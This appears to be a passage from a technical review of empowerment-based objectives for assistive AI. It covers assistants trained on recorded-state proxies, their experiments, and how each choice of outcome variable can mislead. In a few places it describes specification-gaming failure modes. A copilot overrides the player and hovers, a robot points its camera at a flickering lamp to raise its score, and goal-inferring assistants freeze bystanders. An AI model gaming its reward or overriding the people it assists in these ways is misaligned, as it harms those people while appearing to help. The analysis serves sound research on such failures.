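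Assistants have a practical reason to calculate a person's empowerment from the full state. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* explains that an agent that uses empowerment to choose its actions has to distinguish between states of its environment. But an assistant that calculates the score given the layout is assuming that the person knows the layout too. It could avoid this by predicting what the buttons will do from its own knowledge of the layout, while scoring the person's control given only what the person knows.

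In their simulations, Salge and Polani corrected for the outcome side by giving the human separate sensors. They did not correct for the context side because, for simplicity, they calculated every value from the objective state of the room. They note that one could use an agent's own context instead without changing the concept.

For an assistant that conditions on the layout, the unlabelled panel already scores 2 bits, so it gains nothing by labelling the buttons. If labelling takes any effort, the assistant does better not to bother. The figures given what the person knows are quite different:

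| Buttons labelled | Capacity given the layout | Capacity given what the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| One | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Two | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Three or four | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With one label, the person can open the labelled door or press another button and get one of the other three doors at random, so there are two distinguishable outcomes. With three labels, they can work out the fourth by elimination.

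Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the one with the lowest entropy that still gives an agent as much control as knowing the full state. An assistant could use it to decide what to explain. For the panel, this context is the layout, and the person doesn't need to know how the wires run behind the wall. The layout takes about 4.6 bits to specify, and three labels are enough to convey it.

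The assistant could also replace the buttons with a voice command that names the door. Csaky distinguishes control that works only for an agent that knows the current state from control that works in any state. He proves that if an agent cannot tell two states apart, and no single sequence of actions reaches a target from both, the agent is not guaranteed to reach it. The voice command works under every layout, so the person can use it without learning anything about the panel. An assistant that conditions on the layout scores the command at 2 bits, the same as the unlabelled buttons.

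The harm from ignoring context depends on whether the person can learn by trying. If only the last door opened stays open, a person who wants a particular door has a one in four chance of getting it with one press, one in two with two, and three in four with three, and is certain to get it with four. Closed-loop empowerment over four presses is therefore 2 bits even without labels, while open-loop empowerment is still zero. Labels matter most when the first press is final, for example if the buttons released four different medicines.

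Effective empowerment can be even more misleading. Someone who presses buttons at random because they can't tell them apart generates the full 2 bits, given the layout, while someone with a labelled panel and a settled preference generates none. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment could therefore score the confused person higher.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a related observation by Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) that randomly swapping the key assignments of an assistive interface leaves the information between a user's commands and the next state unchanged. Reddy, Levine and Dragan therefore add the information between the current state and the user's command to the objective, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive. This would help in the button example, because random pressing carries no information about the person's situation.

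The human can also have context that the assistant lacks. Someone who has lived in a house for 30 years knows what each of its four unlabelled switches does, but a newly delivered robot doesn't. If the robot averages over its own uncertainty, it assigns the panel 0 bits and calculates no loss from pushing a bookcase in front of it. Salge and Polani point out that uncertainty from a poorly trained model lowers an agent's empowerment just as real unpredictability does. They were discussing the agent's own options, but when a robot calculates empowerment for someone else, its ignorance lowers its estimate of that person's options.

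A designer has to fix problems with what people can perceive separately from problems with what they know about the controls. Explaining the 16-setting control to the person in the flat would leave their empowerment over it at zero, because they still couldn't perceive what it did. Similarly, people with a better view of the four doors still wouldn't know which button to press.

### Control over things the person never perceives

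The human's sensors look like the better outcome variable in the hidden control example, but they can miss control that the human cares about. Suppose a donor chooses which of four charities will receive a gift and never hears about it again. The donor has 2 bits of control when measured through the bank's record and none when measured through the donor's own senses. An assistant that measured empowerment through the donor's senses would give the same score to a bank that followed the donor's instructions and to one that sent every gift to the same charity, though the donor would surely object to the second bank.

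The charities and the hidden control are mathematically the same case, because in both the person's control shows up in the record but not in their perception. By the data-processing inequality, the record gives the larger number in both, but the inequality doesn't determine which number is right. That depends on whether the person cares about the outcome. Measuring at the record credits the person with the hidden control, which is worthless to them, while measuring at their senses ignores the choice of charity, which matters to them.

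A receipt that names the charity raises human empowerment to 2 bits, so an assistant that maximised human empowerment would have a reason to send one. But the donor's senses register only the receipt. If the bank sent all the money to one charity and printed whichever name the donor had chosen, human empowerment would still be 2 bits. To exclude the false receipt using Csaky's narrower quantity, someone would first have to decide that the relevant state is the charities' accounts. The false receipt would then be excluded because the donor's choice reaches it without passing through those accounts.

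Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goals by what happens in the world, so the goal "the second charity receives the gift" succeeds or fails whether or not the donor finds out. They assume that the state is fully visible, and say that dropping this assumption would change both how to calculate whether the human can attain a goal and their argument about what an observer can infer. Their results therefore don't cover the person in front of the unlabelled buttons.

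Measuring empowerment at the person's senses doesn't exclude worthless control either. If the hidden control had a display that showed a different colour for each of its 16 settings, human empowerment over it would be 4 bits, and an assistant with the right model of the person's sensors would choose it over the doors. Csaky gives a small example of the same problem for an agent acting on its own behalf. The agent could either inspect a hidden 4-bit value that it needed for its task or set an unrelated 8-bit variable that it could observe. An agent that maximised empowerment over everything it would observe set the unrelated variable, then had to guess the value it needed and succeeded one time in 16. An agent that inspected the hidden value succeeded every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for control that serves none of a person's goals.

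## 2020 to 2022: the first trained assistants and the variables they used

In the examples so far, the designer could say exactly what the person perceives. Training a real assistant is harder because the training process must compute the score thousands of times, sometimes while a person waits. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published four methods that train an assistant, or adjust an interface, by measuring the influence of whoever is being helped. All four take the outcome variable from data the software already holds. In Salge and Polani's terms, this makes most of the scores closer to transfer empowerment than to human empowerment.

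### Counting positions in a grid world

Du and colleagues wanted an alternative to goal inference, in which an assistant watches a person, estimates what they are trying to achieve and helps with that. If the estimate is wrong, the help can do harm. They instead gave the assistant this reward:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp × E_human(s_h)

Here s_a is the assistant's state and s_h is the human's. R_original covers matters unrelated to the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the human's empowerment, and c_emp is the weight on that estimate. The assistant doesn't know the human's goal, but the method defines that goal as one of the possible values of s_h. The method therefore assumes that the recorded state can represent whatever the human wants.

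The first test used a grid where a simulated human heads straight for a goal square. Heavy blocks stand in the way, and a robot can move a block to any free adjacent square. The robot is given the positions of the human and the blocks, but not the goal. To score a situation, the software samples 1,000 trajectories, counts the distinct final arrangements of human and blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count. This equals empowerment if the world has no noise and the sample reaches every outcome.

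The outcome variable includes the blocks, although the human can't push them. If only the human moves in the sampled trajectories, the blocks don't move and the count is the number of squares the human can reach. If the robot's moves vary too, the count also rises with the number of options the robot has.

Du and colleagues reported two situations in detail. In one, two blocks trapped the human in a corner, and in the other, the human was in the centre with a block on each side. They ran 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the human didn't reach the goal within 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

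| Assistant | Human in corner | Human in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Human empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Robot that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

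Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the goal. The human waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and neither did anything further. A robot that maximises empowerment would move the block because the block obstructs the human. But this robot also clears paths the human doesn't need. In the centre, the human took almost twice as many steps with it as with a goal-inference robot that had a short, correct list of candidate goals.

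This grid world is a favourable case for using the recorded state. Every goal is a square, and the score counts the squares the human can reach, so more empowerment almost always means a better chance of success. In the published reviews of the paper by Du and colleagues, one reviewer made the same point about both of the paper's test environments and asked for a harder one with hazards or obstacles.

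### From a count to a variance

Counting doesn't work when positions are continuous, because almost every trajectory ends somewhere slightly different. Existing ways of estimating empowerment in such cases were too slow for training with a person in the loop, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. Their software runs the simulation several times from the current state with random actions, flattens the final state vectors into one list of numbers and returns the variance of that list.

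Variance and empowerment agree under certain conditions. Suppose the outcome is a single number, equal to the effect of the person's actions plus normally distributed noise. Empowerment is then the channel capacity, ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the variance that the actions cause and N is the variance of the noise. The proxy measures P + N, so if N is the same in every situation, a higher variance always means higher empowerment. Du and colleagues state this assumption about N, and also assume that the noise is small compared with the effects of the actions.

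One reviewer suggested that if the noise varied, a wheelchair that used the proxy to empower its occupant might prefer jaywalking to a pedestrian crossing, because jaywalking has many possible outcomes and the crossing almost always leads to the other side of the road. For example, suppose P is 3 and N is 1 at the crossing, while P is 1 and N is 15 in traffic. The proxy is then 4 at the crossing and 16 in traffic, but the capacity is 1 bit at the crossing and about 0.05 bits in traffic.

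Even without noise, variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment measures how many there are. If a person can reach only positions 0 and 10, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach every whole number from 0 to 7, the variance is 5.25 and the empowerment is 3 bits.

The variance proxy also depends on units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the variance by 10,000 but leaves empowerment unchanged, because the outcomes are just as distinguishable. A designer who passes a whole state vector to the proxy therefore weights each coordinate partly by the units it was recorded in.

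This can happen in Lunar Lander, the video game Du and colleagues used for their main experiment. The player steers a small spacecraft onto a landing site with a main engine and two side thrusters. The state vector holds the lander's position, velocity, tilt, angular velocity and two sensors for contact with the ground. Its units are inconsistent, according to the documentation of the current version, Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*. One recorded unit of horizontal position stands for 10 units of distance, one of height for about 6.7, and one of tilt for 1 radian, or 57 degrees. The same physical spread therefore adds 2.25 times as much variance in height as in horizontal position. If the whole vector went into the proxy, being able to tip the lander 57 degrees either way would count as much as being able to reach either edge of the screen.

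Du and colleagues avoided most of this by using only the lander's final positions, over 10 simulated trajectories. Flattening can still cause a problem because the variance of the flattened list, taken literally, is the average variance of the coordinates plus the variance of their averages, which has nothing to do with influence. If all 10 trajectories end with the lander at horizontal position 0 and height 1, the list holds ten 0s and ten 1s, with a variance of 0.25. If they all end on the ground at position 0, the variance is zero. The pilot has no control in either case, but the first case scores higher. Calculating a separate variance for each coordinate removes this error but leaves the problem of units.

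Coordinates that the player never notices count toward the variance in the same way. Suppose the simulator also logged the temperature of the fuel tank, which depends on how the engines fire. A hidden variable like this adds a fixed number of bits to empowerment, as the hidden control did in the flat. Its contribution to the variance also depends on its units, so logging the temperature in thousandths of a degree could make it outweigh everything the player can see.

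Du and colleagues supported the proxy by showing that on a simulated pendulum it is highest at the upright position, as empowerment is. In the grid world, the human reached the goal almost as often with the proxy as with the count, but took about 40% more steps in the centre and almost 70% more in the corner. The human failed to reach the goal in one in 100 corner trials. Both tests used simple states that the researchers understood in advance.

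### A copilot for real players

In the Lunar Lander experiment, the player and a trained copilot controlled the same spacecraft. The copilot replaced the player's command only when it estimated the command to be worse than the best available action by more than a set margin. It was rewarded for landing at the site but was not given the site's location, only a memory of the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues compared this copilot with one that also received the variance bonus, with c_emp set to 0.001.

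The bonus helped in three of four cases with simulated pilots. A pilot who chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 8.5% of episodes with the ordinary copilot and in 30.7% with the bonus. A pilot who kept repeating old commands did about equally well with either copilot (38.4% and 37.3%).

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part in a study. After 25 practice episodes, each played 50 with each copilot, in a balanced order and without being told how the copilots differed. They landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference that was highly statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated their control over the lander's movement higher with it (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after a correction for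 the number of questions.

Several players said that the copilot with the bonus kept the lander more stable but left them less control over the side thrusters. Whether the copilot increased their control depends on the outcome variable. They had less control over which thruster fired at a given moment, but the higher landing rate suggests they had more control over where the lander came down.

The simulated trajectories fire the lander's engines at random, so the bonus depends on how much anyone steering from that position could achieve, not on whether the player's commands have any effect. Du and colleagues note that the human's empowerment and the copilot's are coupled in this task. When they set c_emp too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

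### What the reviewers asked

In the published reviews, the first reviewer wanted the paper to explain how the proxy depends on the way the state space is formulated, how much the proxy differs from true empowerment, and how the weight c_emp changes behaviour. This reviewer also thought it was too strong to call the method an application of empowerment. Another reviewer asked whether the proxy gave the copilot an incentive to prevent landing, since trajectories that start near the ground end close together.

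In their reply, the researchers agreed that it did. A copilot that mainly pursued empowerment could prevent landing altogether, so the reward for landing was necessary. They also conceded that empowerment misleads an assistant when the human has to give up options to reach a goal, such as one inside a tunnel. They acknowledged that a copilot that remembers the player's commands will implicitly try to infer the landing site, though without a list of candidate sites. The Lunar Lander result is therefore evidence for a combination of goal inference and a stability bonus, not for empowerment alone.

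They also added the grid world results for the proxy and acknowledged that noise that differs between situations would mislead it. But they didn't analyse the choice of state variables, and they left a rigorous study of the proxy to future work. The reviewer who had asked for the analysis still found it unclear how the method would scale to more complex state spaces, but supported acceptance.

### A grid centred on the person

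Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof trained a robot to cross a space full of people without getting in their way in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a few months before the work of Du and colleagues. They took the idea of human empowerment from Salge and Polani. Their outcome variable is a map of the person's surroundings one time step later, drawn as a grid centred on the person. Each cell records whether a neighbour is there and how fast that neighbour is moving.

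Of the four methods, this one's outcome variable is closest to a human's sensors, because it describes the world from where the person stands. But the designers specified it, and it differs from what a person perceives. The grid covers the area behind the person's back and leaves out walls and furniture, which the researchers hoped to add later. Controlling the grid also differs from being free to move. Someone alone in an empty hall can walk anywhere, but the grid stays empty whatever they do, so their exact empowerment is zero.

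The reward gives empowerment a weight of 0.75 and ordinary navigation a weight of 0.25. The navigation part rewards reaching the goal and penalises collisions and coming too close. Neural networks estimate a lower bound on empowerment, using a hypothetical policy for each person instead of a record of what that person would do.

Van der Heiden and colleagues tested the robot in 500 simulated scenarios with five simulated people, who took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their goals. They took the same time when they couldn't see the robot and it had to do all the avoiding. With the best competing learned method, the people took 10.7 seconds, and the robot reached its own goal only 0.3 seconds sooner than the empowerment-trained robot. The study also had 30 people each steer one simulated pedestrian across the robot's path and rate the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment-trained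 robot had the highest median rating.

The penalty for coming too close already encourages some consideration for others, but the competing method had a similar penalty and still delayed people. The empowerment term therefore probably made a difference. The researchers didn't try another outcome variable, so the results don't show whether this grid was necessary.

### Reachable states as choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to give another agent, the leader, more choice. They decided against empowerment because calculating it for someone else requires knowing that agent's possible actions and having a simulator to try them in. They wanted the helper to learn from watching alone, and they proposed three measures:

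- Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader can reach in n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the state after n steps, given how the leader actually behaves.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Discrete and entropic choice use the complete recorded state as the outcome variable. The state includes the helper's position as well as the leader's, so a helper could raise the score by moving unpredictably, a problem that the grid world of Du and colleagues may share. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore calculate the entropy given the helper's actions, and in practice assume that the helper stands still for the next n steps. This removes the differences that the helper causes but keeps every difference that the leader causes, whether or not the leader could perceive it.

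Entropic choice equals the information between actions and outcomes only in a world without noise. If gusts of wind blew the leader around, its entropic choice would rise as its control fell. Immediate choice has no outcome variable and assumes that different actions always lead to different states, so four doors into the same room count as 2 bits when the leader picks evenly among them. Both measures also depend on the leader's habits, so a settled preference looks like a lack of choice, as it does with effective empowerment.

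The researchers tested the helper in two small grids. In one, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader. In the other, it had to stay out of the entrance to a dead end that contained the leader's target. The helper did both when it had a long horizon and put enough weight on the future. With the same weight but a short horizon, it blocked the dead end because a leader inside would have few options. This is the tunnel problem that Du and colleagues acknowledged.

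Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' published code in both grids, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The assistant held the door open only at horizons of 2 to 5 steps and kept clear of the dead end only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 steps worked in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the proxy mixes the empowerment of both agents, but they didn't test this.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in two larger games. In a foraging game in which two agents must cooperate to collect apples, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. The researchers attribute this to the choice score giving feedback at every step, while the leader's reward mostly arrived when it was caught. In both games, they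 calculated choice from the action probabilities of the leader's trained policy. A helper for a person would have to estimate those probabilities from behaviour, and the study had no human participants.

### Commands and next states

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) studied interfaces that translate a user's signals, such as eye movements or hand gestures, into the actions of a computer or robot. They wanted to improve an interface without knowing the user's task or asking for feedback. They started from I(x; s′ | s), the information that the user's command x gives about the next state s′, given the current state s. The outcome variable, s′, is the next recorded state.

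As already mentioned, scrambling the keys of an interface leaves this quantity unchanged, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later proved a general result of this kind, for relabelled goals. With the term that Reddy and colleagues add as a remedy, I(s; x), the score becomes:

I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = I(x; (s, s′))

The added term is high when the user gives varied commands overall but responds consistently to each situation. Reddy and colleagues explain that consistency alone isn't enough, because an interface could frustrate a user into always giving the same command, which would be consistent but useless.

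The remedy can still reward random input. The sum equals H(x) − H(x | s, s′), the entropy of the commands minus the uncertainty about the command that remains once both states are known. On a working keyboard, the character that appears reveals which key the user pressed, so the subtracted part is zero and the score is just the entropy of the keypresses. Single letters of English text have an entropy of about 4.2 bits, while hitting 26 keys at random produces 4.7, so the exact score would rank a confused typist above a fluent one. Randomness lowers the added term, but it raises the original term by the same amount.

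In the four-button example, the added term gives 2 bits to the person with labelled buttons who always wants the same door, because the button they press depends on the layout. The person who presses at random already had 2 bits from the original term, so the added term only makes their scores equal.

In experiments, the score nevertheless tracked how well people performed. Reddy and colleagues applied it to 540,000 recorded time steps from earlier studies of typing, robot control and games. Its average rank correlation with task performance was 0.43, and in each of the five domains users performed best with the interface that had the highest score. They then had 12 people steer a cursor with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by an unknown angle. The software adjusted the angle to raise the score, and in under 30 minutes people were reaching targets much faster than with random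 angles. In this experiment, the score's correlation with performance was 0.87.

One likely reason is that confused users often got stuck at the edge of the screen, where many different commands leave the cursor in the same place, which raises the subtracted part of the formula. The score was also an estimate from a neural network trained briefly on little data, which may predict erratic commands less accurately than an exact calculation would.

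The software tended to settle on a rotation of either 0 or 180 degrees, the latter of which reverses every movement. Participants found the reversed mouse fairly easy to handle, in line with Salge and Polani's expectation that people can learn any consistent mapping. The method therefore seems to find mappings that people can learn, though not necessarily ones they would expect.

Reddy and colleagues chose the state variables separately for each task. For typing, the state was the button that the interface selected. For a simulated robot arm, it was a list of 142 or 151 variables. For recordings of Lunar Lander, it was only the horizontal position, although the game also records height, speed and tilt. They don't report how the results would change with other variables, but they do show that the results depend on when the outcome is measured. In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, to prevent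 crashes, an assistant ignored many of the player's commands. When the outcome was measured one step ahead, the score was strongly negatively correlated with performance, because the player had little influence on the next position. When the outcome was measured at the end of the episode, the correlation was positive, because the assistant had kept the player in the game.

### Why the researchers chose recorded variables

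Speed was the main reason for the variance proxy. Du and colleagues say they put computational efficiency well ahead of numerical accuracy because the copilot had to train while people played. Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in their larger games because predicting states many steps ahead took too much computation. Reddy and colleagues stopped training their estimator early so users wouldn't have to wait between episodes.

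With recorded variables, the designer also doesn't have to build the model of human perception that Salge and Polani thought a robot would need. The software already provides grid positions, a lander's coordinates or the character on a screen. This shortcut was fairly safe in most of these tasks, because the researchers picked variables that the person or simulated agent could observe, such as the position of a cursor. It is riskier to use everything the software records.

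The third reason is that none of the methods needs to identify a goal. Du and colleagues wanted to avoid the harm from a wrong guess, Reddy and colleagues wanted to help users whose tasks the designer can't anticipate, and van der Heiden and colleagues wanted to avoid writing a cost function for polite behaviour. Choosing the outcome variable still requires some judgement about goals, because a designer who records only horizontal position has decided that this is what the user wants to control.

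None of the four studies compared a score based on recorded variables with one based on what the human perceives. Reddy and colleagues say the two could differ, because a user can look around the room while an interface without a camera does not record what the user sees. They suggest extending their method to learn from the stream of commands alone, without any recorded state.

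## 2024 to 2026: learned representations, shared states and text

Reddy and colleagues had suggested doing without the recorded state, but the next assistants used more of it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* made this practical by training neural networks to estimate influence over the whole state.

The assistant maximises the sum of effective empowerment over the whole interaction, with later steps counting for less, so it has a reason to give up some of the human's influence now in exchange for more later. An assistant that the researchers trained to consider only the current step did far worse.

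### Estimating influence by matching

The estimate compares how likely the future that happened was with and without knowledge of the human's action. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of four doors, takes the third and ends up in the third room. That outcome had a probability of 1 given the action and 1/4 without it, a ratio of 4, or 2 bits. The average number of bits over many moments is the mutual information.

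Estimating such probabilities directly is hard when each state is an image-like grid with many cells. The method has networks solve a matching task instead:

1. The software collects many moments of play. For each, it keeps the state, both agents' actions and the state a random number of steps later.
2. One network turns the state and both actions into a list of numbers, and another turns the later state into a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a matching score. Training pushes the score up for a moment paired with its own future, and down for a moment paired with futures taken from other moments.
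3. After enough training, the score approximates the logarithm of how much more likely this future is after this moment than it is in general, give or take a constant.
4. A third network learns the same task without seeing the human's action.
5. The software subtracts the second score from the first. The general likelihood of the future cancels out, which leaves the comparison in the example of the doors. The result is the assistant's reward for that step.

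A constant remains in the result, but it doesn't change which policy is best if the assistant can't affect the length of the interaction. All three networks need many examples of the human's behavior, but none needs a simulator or a list of goals.

### What the networks receive

The researchers state their assumption about perception: "we do not have separate observations for the human and robot." Each state describes both agents and everything else in the environment. The networks receive this state as a stack of grid layers, with the actions added as further layers. The network that encodes the outcome receives the complete later state, including the assistant's position.

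No part of the method represents what the human perceives. With a shared state, human empowerment and transfer empowerment are identical, as Salge and Polani had warned. The matching task doesn't separate them either, because it rewards the networks for using any recorded feature that helps match a moment with its future. If the human's action helps predict a feature that the human can't see, that feature adds to the score.

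The researchers list the shared state as one limitation and warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the reward. For example, a robot with a movable camera could raise its score by pointing the camera at a lamp that the person keeps switching on and off, without giving the person any more control. They plan to test the method in settings where the human's state is only partly observable.

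### Results in grids and kitchens

The first experiment used the grid of Du and colleagues, in which an assistant moves blocks out of a simulated human's way. With the original two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the older variance proxy but eventually performed about as well. With five, seven and ten blocks, the new method earned clearly higher rewards, while the proxy did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

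The second experiment used Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A simulated cook, trained to imitate how people play, took the human's role. The assistant moved ingredients and dishes. Average scores in three kitchens were as follows.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
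| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment performed best in every kitchen, but the baselines were weak. The random assistant matched or beat the variance proxy in every kitchen and beat reward inference by a wide margin in the Cramped Room.

The researchers describe one episode in the Coordination Ring that shows how the objective works. The assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Finishing the nearly full pot would have produced a dish sooner, but following the human's lead made the human's choice of pot matter more.

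In both experiments, the recorded state was roughly what a player would see on the screen, and the simulated human could read all of it, so the assumption of a shared state was true. Neither experiment included a variable that the software records but the human can't perceive, like the hidden control in the flat, so the results don't show how the method would treat one.

### A guarantee for people who might want anything

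The researchers also proved a theorem that links effective empowerment to what the human achieves:

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

E is effective empowerment, and e is the constant, about 2.718. J is the human's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals the human might have. β measures how reliably the human picks better actions over worse ones. At β = 0 the human acts at random, and at high β the human almost always takes the best action. The theorem applies when the horizon is long enough and every state can eventually be reached.

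Since J must be at least (e / β) × √E, an assistant that raises E also raises the lower bound on the human's reward. The bound is low for competent people, who have a high β. With an effective empowerment of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), it is 0.27 when β is 10 and 0.027 when β is 100.

The published proof has a gap at the step that brings in reward, where the information a choice gives about the human's goal is supposed to be at most (β/e)² times the square of the choice's expected value. Suppose a human with β = 1 chooses once among ten actions, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, is worth 1 while the rest are worth nothing. The choice then gives 0.073 nats of information about the goal, but the claimed limit is 0.007. The proof then lets the horizon grow without bound, but it doesn't show that this removes the problem.

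The theorem's assumption about goals matters more for the choice of outcome variable. Under this assumption, the human's reward is a list of values, one for each recorded state, drawn at random with no state favoured. Adding a variable to the record multiplies the number of states, and the theorem assumes that the human is as likely to care about the new distinctions as about the old ones.

In the flat with two doors and a hidden control, the doors have 4 arrangements and the control has 16 settings, so the record distinguishes 64 states. The theorem assumes that the person's values for these states are random and add up to 1. If the doors are unlocked and the control is disconnected, the person can choose the best of 4 states, which is worth 0.033 on average. If the doors are locked and the control is connected, the person can choose the best of 16, which is worth 0.053 on average. Under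 this assumption, the person is about 60% better off locked in with a control whose effects they can't perceive.

The researchers note that their argument also works for other distributions of goals if it includes a correction term favouring the states that people are more likely to want. To write this term, a designer would have to say which recorded differences matter to people, and empowerment was attractive partly because it avoided that judgement.

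### Does behaviour pick out the useful states?

The researchers respond to the objection that their measure counts too much. They argue that effective empowerment "empowers the human to reach the desired states, not all states" because it depends on what the human actually does, and people don't usually use controls that do nothing for them.

The argument works for a control that the person ignores. If the person in the flat never touches the hidden control, their actions carry no information through it, so connecting it adds nothing to the score, whereas it would add 4 bits to maximised empowerment. An assistant that watches behaviour would therefore leave the control unconnected and unlock the doors, provided the person uses the doors in varied ways.

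It doesn't work for side effects that the person never notices. Suppose someone walks to the same armchair by any of four routes and doesn't care which. Their feet leave traces too faint to see, but a cleaning robot's dirt sensor picks them up. As long as the carpet stays undisturbed, later readings reveal the route, which is worth 2 bits. Vacuuming erases those bits, so this measure gives the robot a reason to leave the carpet dirty. The person's behaviour doesn't correct this, because the person walks all the time.

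The argument from behaviour also fits poorly with the theorem. The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over all recorded states, while the argument assumes that people want only some of them. The more strongly a person's behaviour favours a few useful states, the less that person resembles the human in the theorem.

The researchers themselves give a case that behaviour doesn't settle. A family that decides to have a child will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but the researchers don't want assistants to discourage families from having children. This conflict would not arise if the measure reliably followed what people want.

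### A grid around each pedestrian

*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) did start from the human's point of view. It used human empowerment to evaluate robots that move through crowds, not to train them. Existing metrics mostly measure whether the robot reaches its goal, avoids collisions and keeps out of people's personal space. Baddam and colleagues wanted one that shows how much a robot limits what the people around it can do. They describe empowerment as the ability to influence one's future states "and observe those changes".

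Their outcome variable is the same kind of person-centred grid that van der Heiden and colleagues used in 2020. A network trained on recorded movements represents the pedestrian's choices. The formula maximises over behaviours, but the network learns to copy what pedestrians did, so the result is closer to effective empowerment.

Like the earlier grid, the map covers the area behind the pedestrian and leaves out walls. Real pedestrians also can't see through a crowd, and they judge other people's speed only roughly. Baddam and colleagues define a pedestrian's complete state as also joining the maps of all the neighbouring humans, so it includes the surroundings of people some distance away. They say in one place that a cell marks a neighbouring agent and in another that it marks a human, so it is unclear whether the robot appears on the map.

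The grid better describes the pedestrians in the experiments. These simulated pedestrians steered by ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance rule that uses the positions and velocities of nearby agents. The simulation placed a robot and several pedestrians on a circle and had each cross to the opposite side. Empowerment fell as everyone converged on the centre and recovered once they had passed. It was also lower in larger crowds.

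Baddam and colleagues then ran 500 trials with each of four ways of steering the robot, including one that drove straight ahead at constant speed. The differences in empowerment between the four were highly significant overall. The robot that drove straight ahead and one trained with a method called soft actor-critic each differed from all the others. The metric is therefore sensitive to how a robot moves, but this doesn't show that it agrees with pedestrians' judgments.

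There is some reason to doubt the empowerment scores. The robot that drove straight ahead succeeded in only 5% of its trials, while the soft actor-critic robot succeeded in 99%. Baddam and colleagues explain that a method with a lower success rate can score higher on empowerment because the averages include failed trials and a collision ends a trial early. They call for user studies to find out whether the metric matches how people perceive a robot's behaviour.

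### One definition, two outcome variables

A paper's code can also use a different outcome variable from the one in its definition. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a bystander when an assistant works to empower someone else. It defines empowerment as the mutual information between an agent's next few actions and the joint state after them, which includes the user, the bystander, the assistant, the goals and any other task-relevant features.

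The procedure in their appendix measures something much smaller. For each first move an agent could make, the software simulates many short futures in which the agent's later moves and everyone else's moves are random. It records only the square where the agent ends up. The estimate is the mutual information between the first move and that square.

So the definition uses a god's-eye view, and the estimate uses the sensor that Klyubin and colleagues gave their agent in 2005, which reported only the agent's own position. If a user could block the bystander's way by standing in a corridor, the definition would count this as influence but the estimate would not. The estimate is closer to something the agent can perceive, although Yang and colleagues don't present it as a model of perception. Their user and bystander can also see where their goals are.

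The experiments used randomly generated grids of 5 by 5 squares with movable boxes. Yang and colleagues compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random and counted how often the trained one lowered the bystander's empowerment. They varied what the assistant could do, with 100 grids for each version:

- An assistant that could only push neighbouring boxes lowered the bystander's empowerment in 43% of grids when it maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% when it inferred the user's goal.
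- If it could pull boxes as well, the figures were 56% and 61%.
- If it could move any box from anywhere, they were 31% and 58%.
- If it could also freeze the bystander for three steps, they were 27% and 96%.

The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander constantly, probably because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The assistant that maximised empowerment mostly didn't. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the simulated futures used to estimate empowerment, in which the bystander already moves at random, so freezing it raises the score little. This simplification, made to speed up the calculation, may therefore have protected the bystander. The researchers didn't try another estimate, so they can't say how much of the protection would remain with a different one.

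Using only the agent's position also captures harm poorly. In one grid, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, and the bystander repeatedly tried and failed to reach it. Measured by position, the bystander had lost access to one square among many, and the outcome variable doesn't mark that square as its goal.

Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

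### Program text as the outcome

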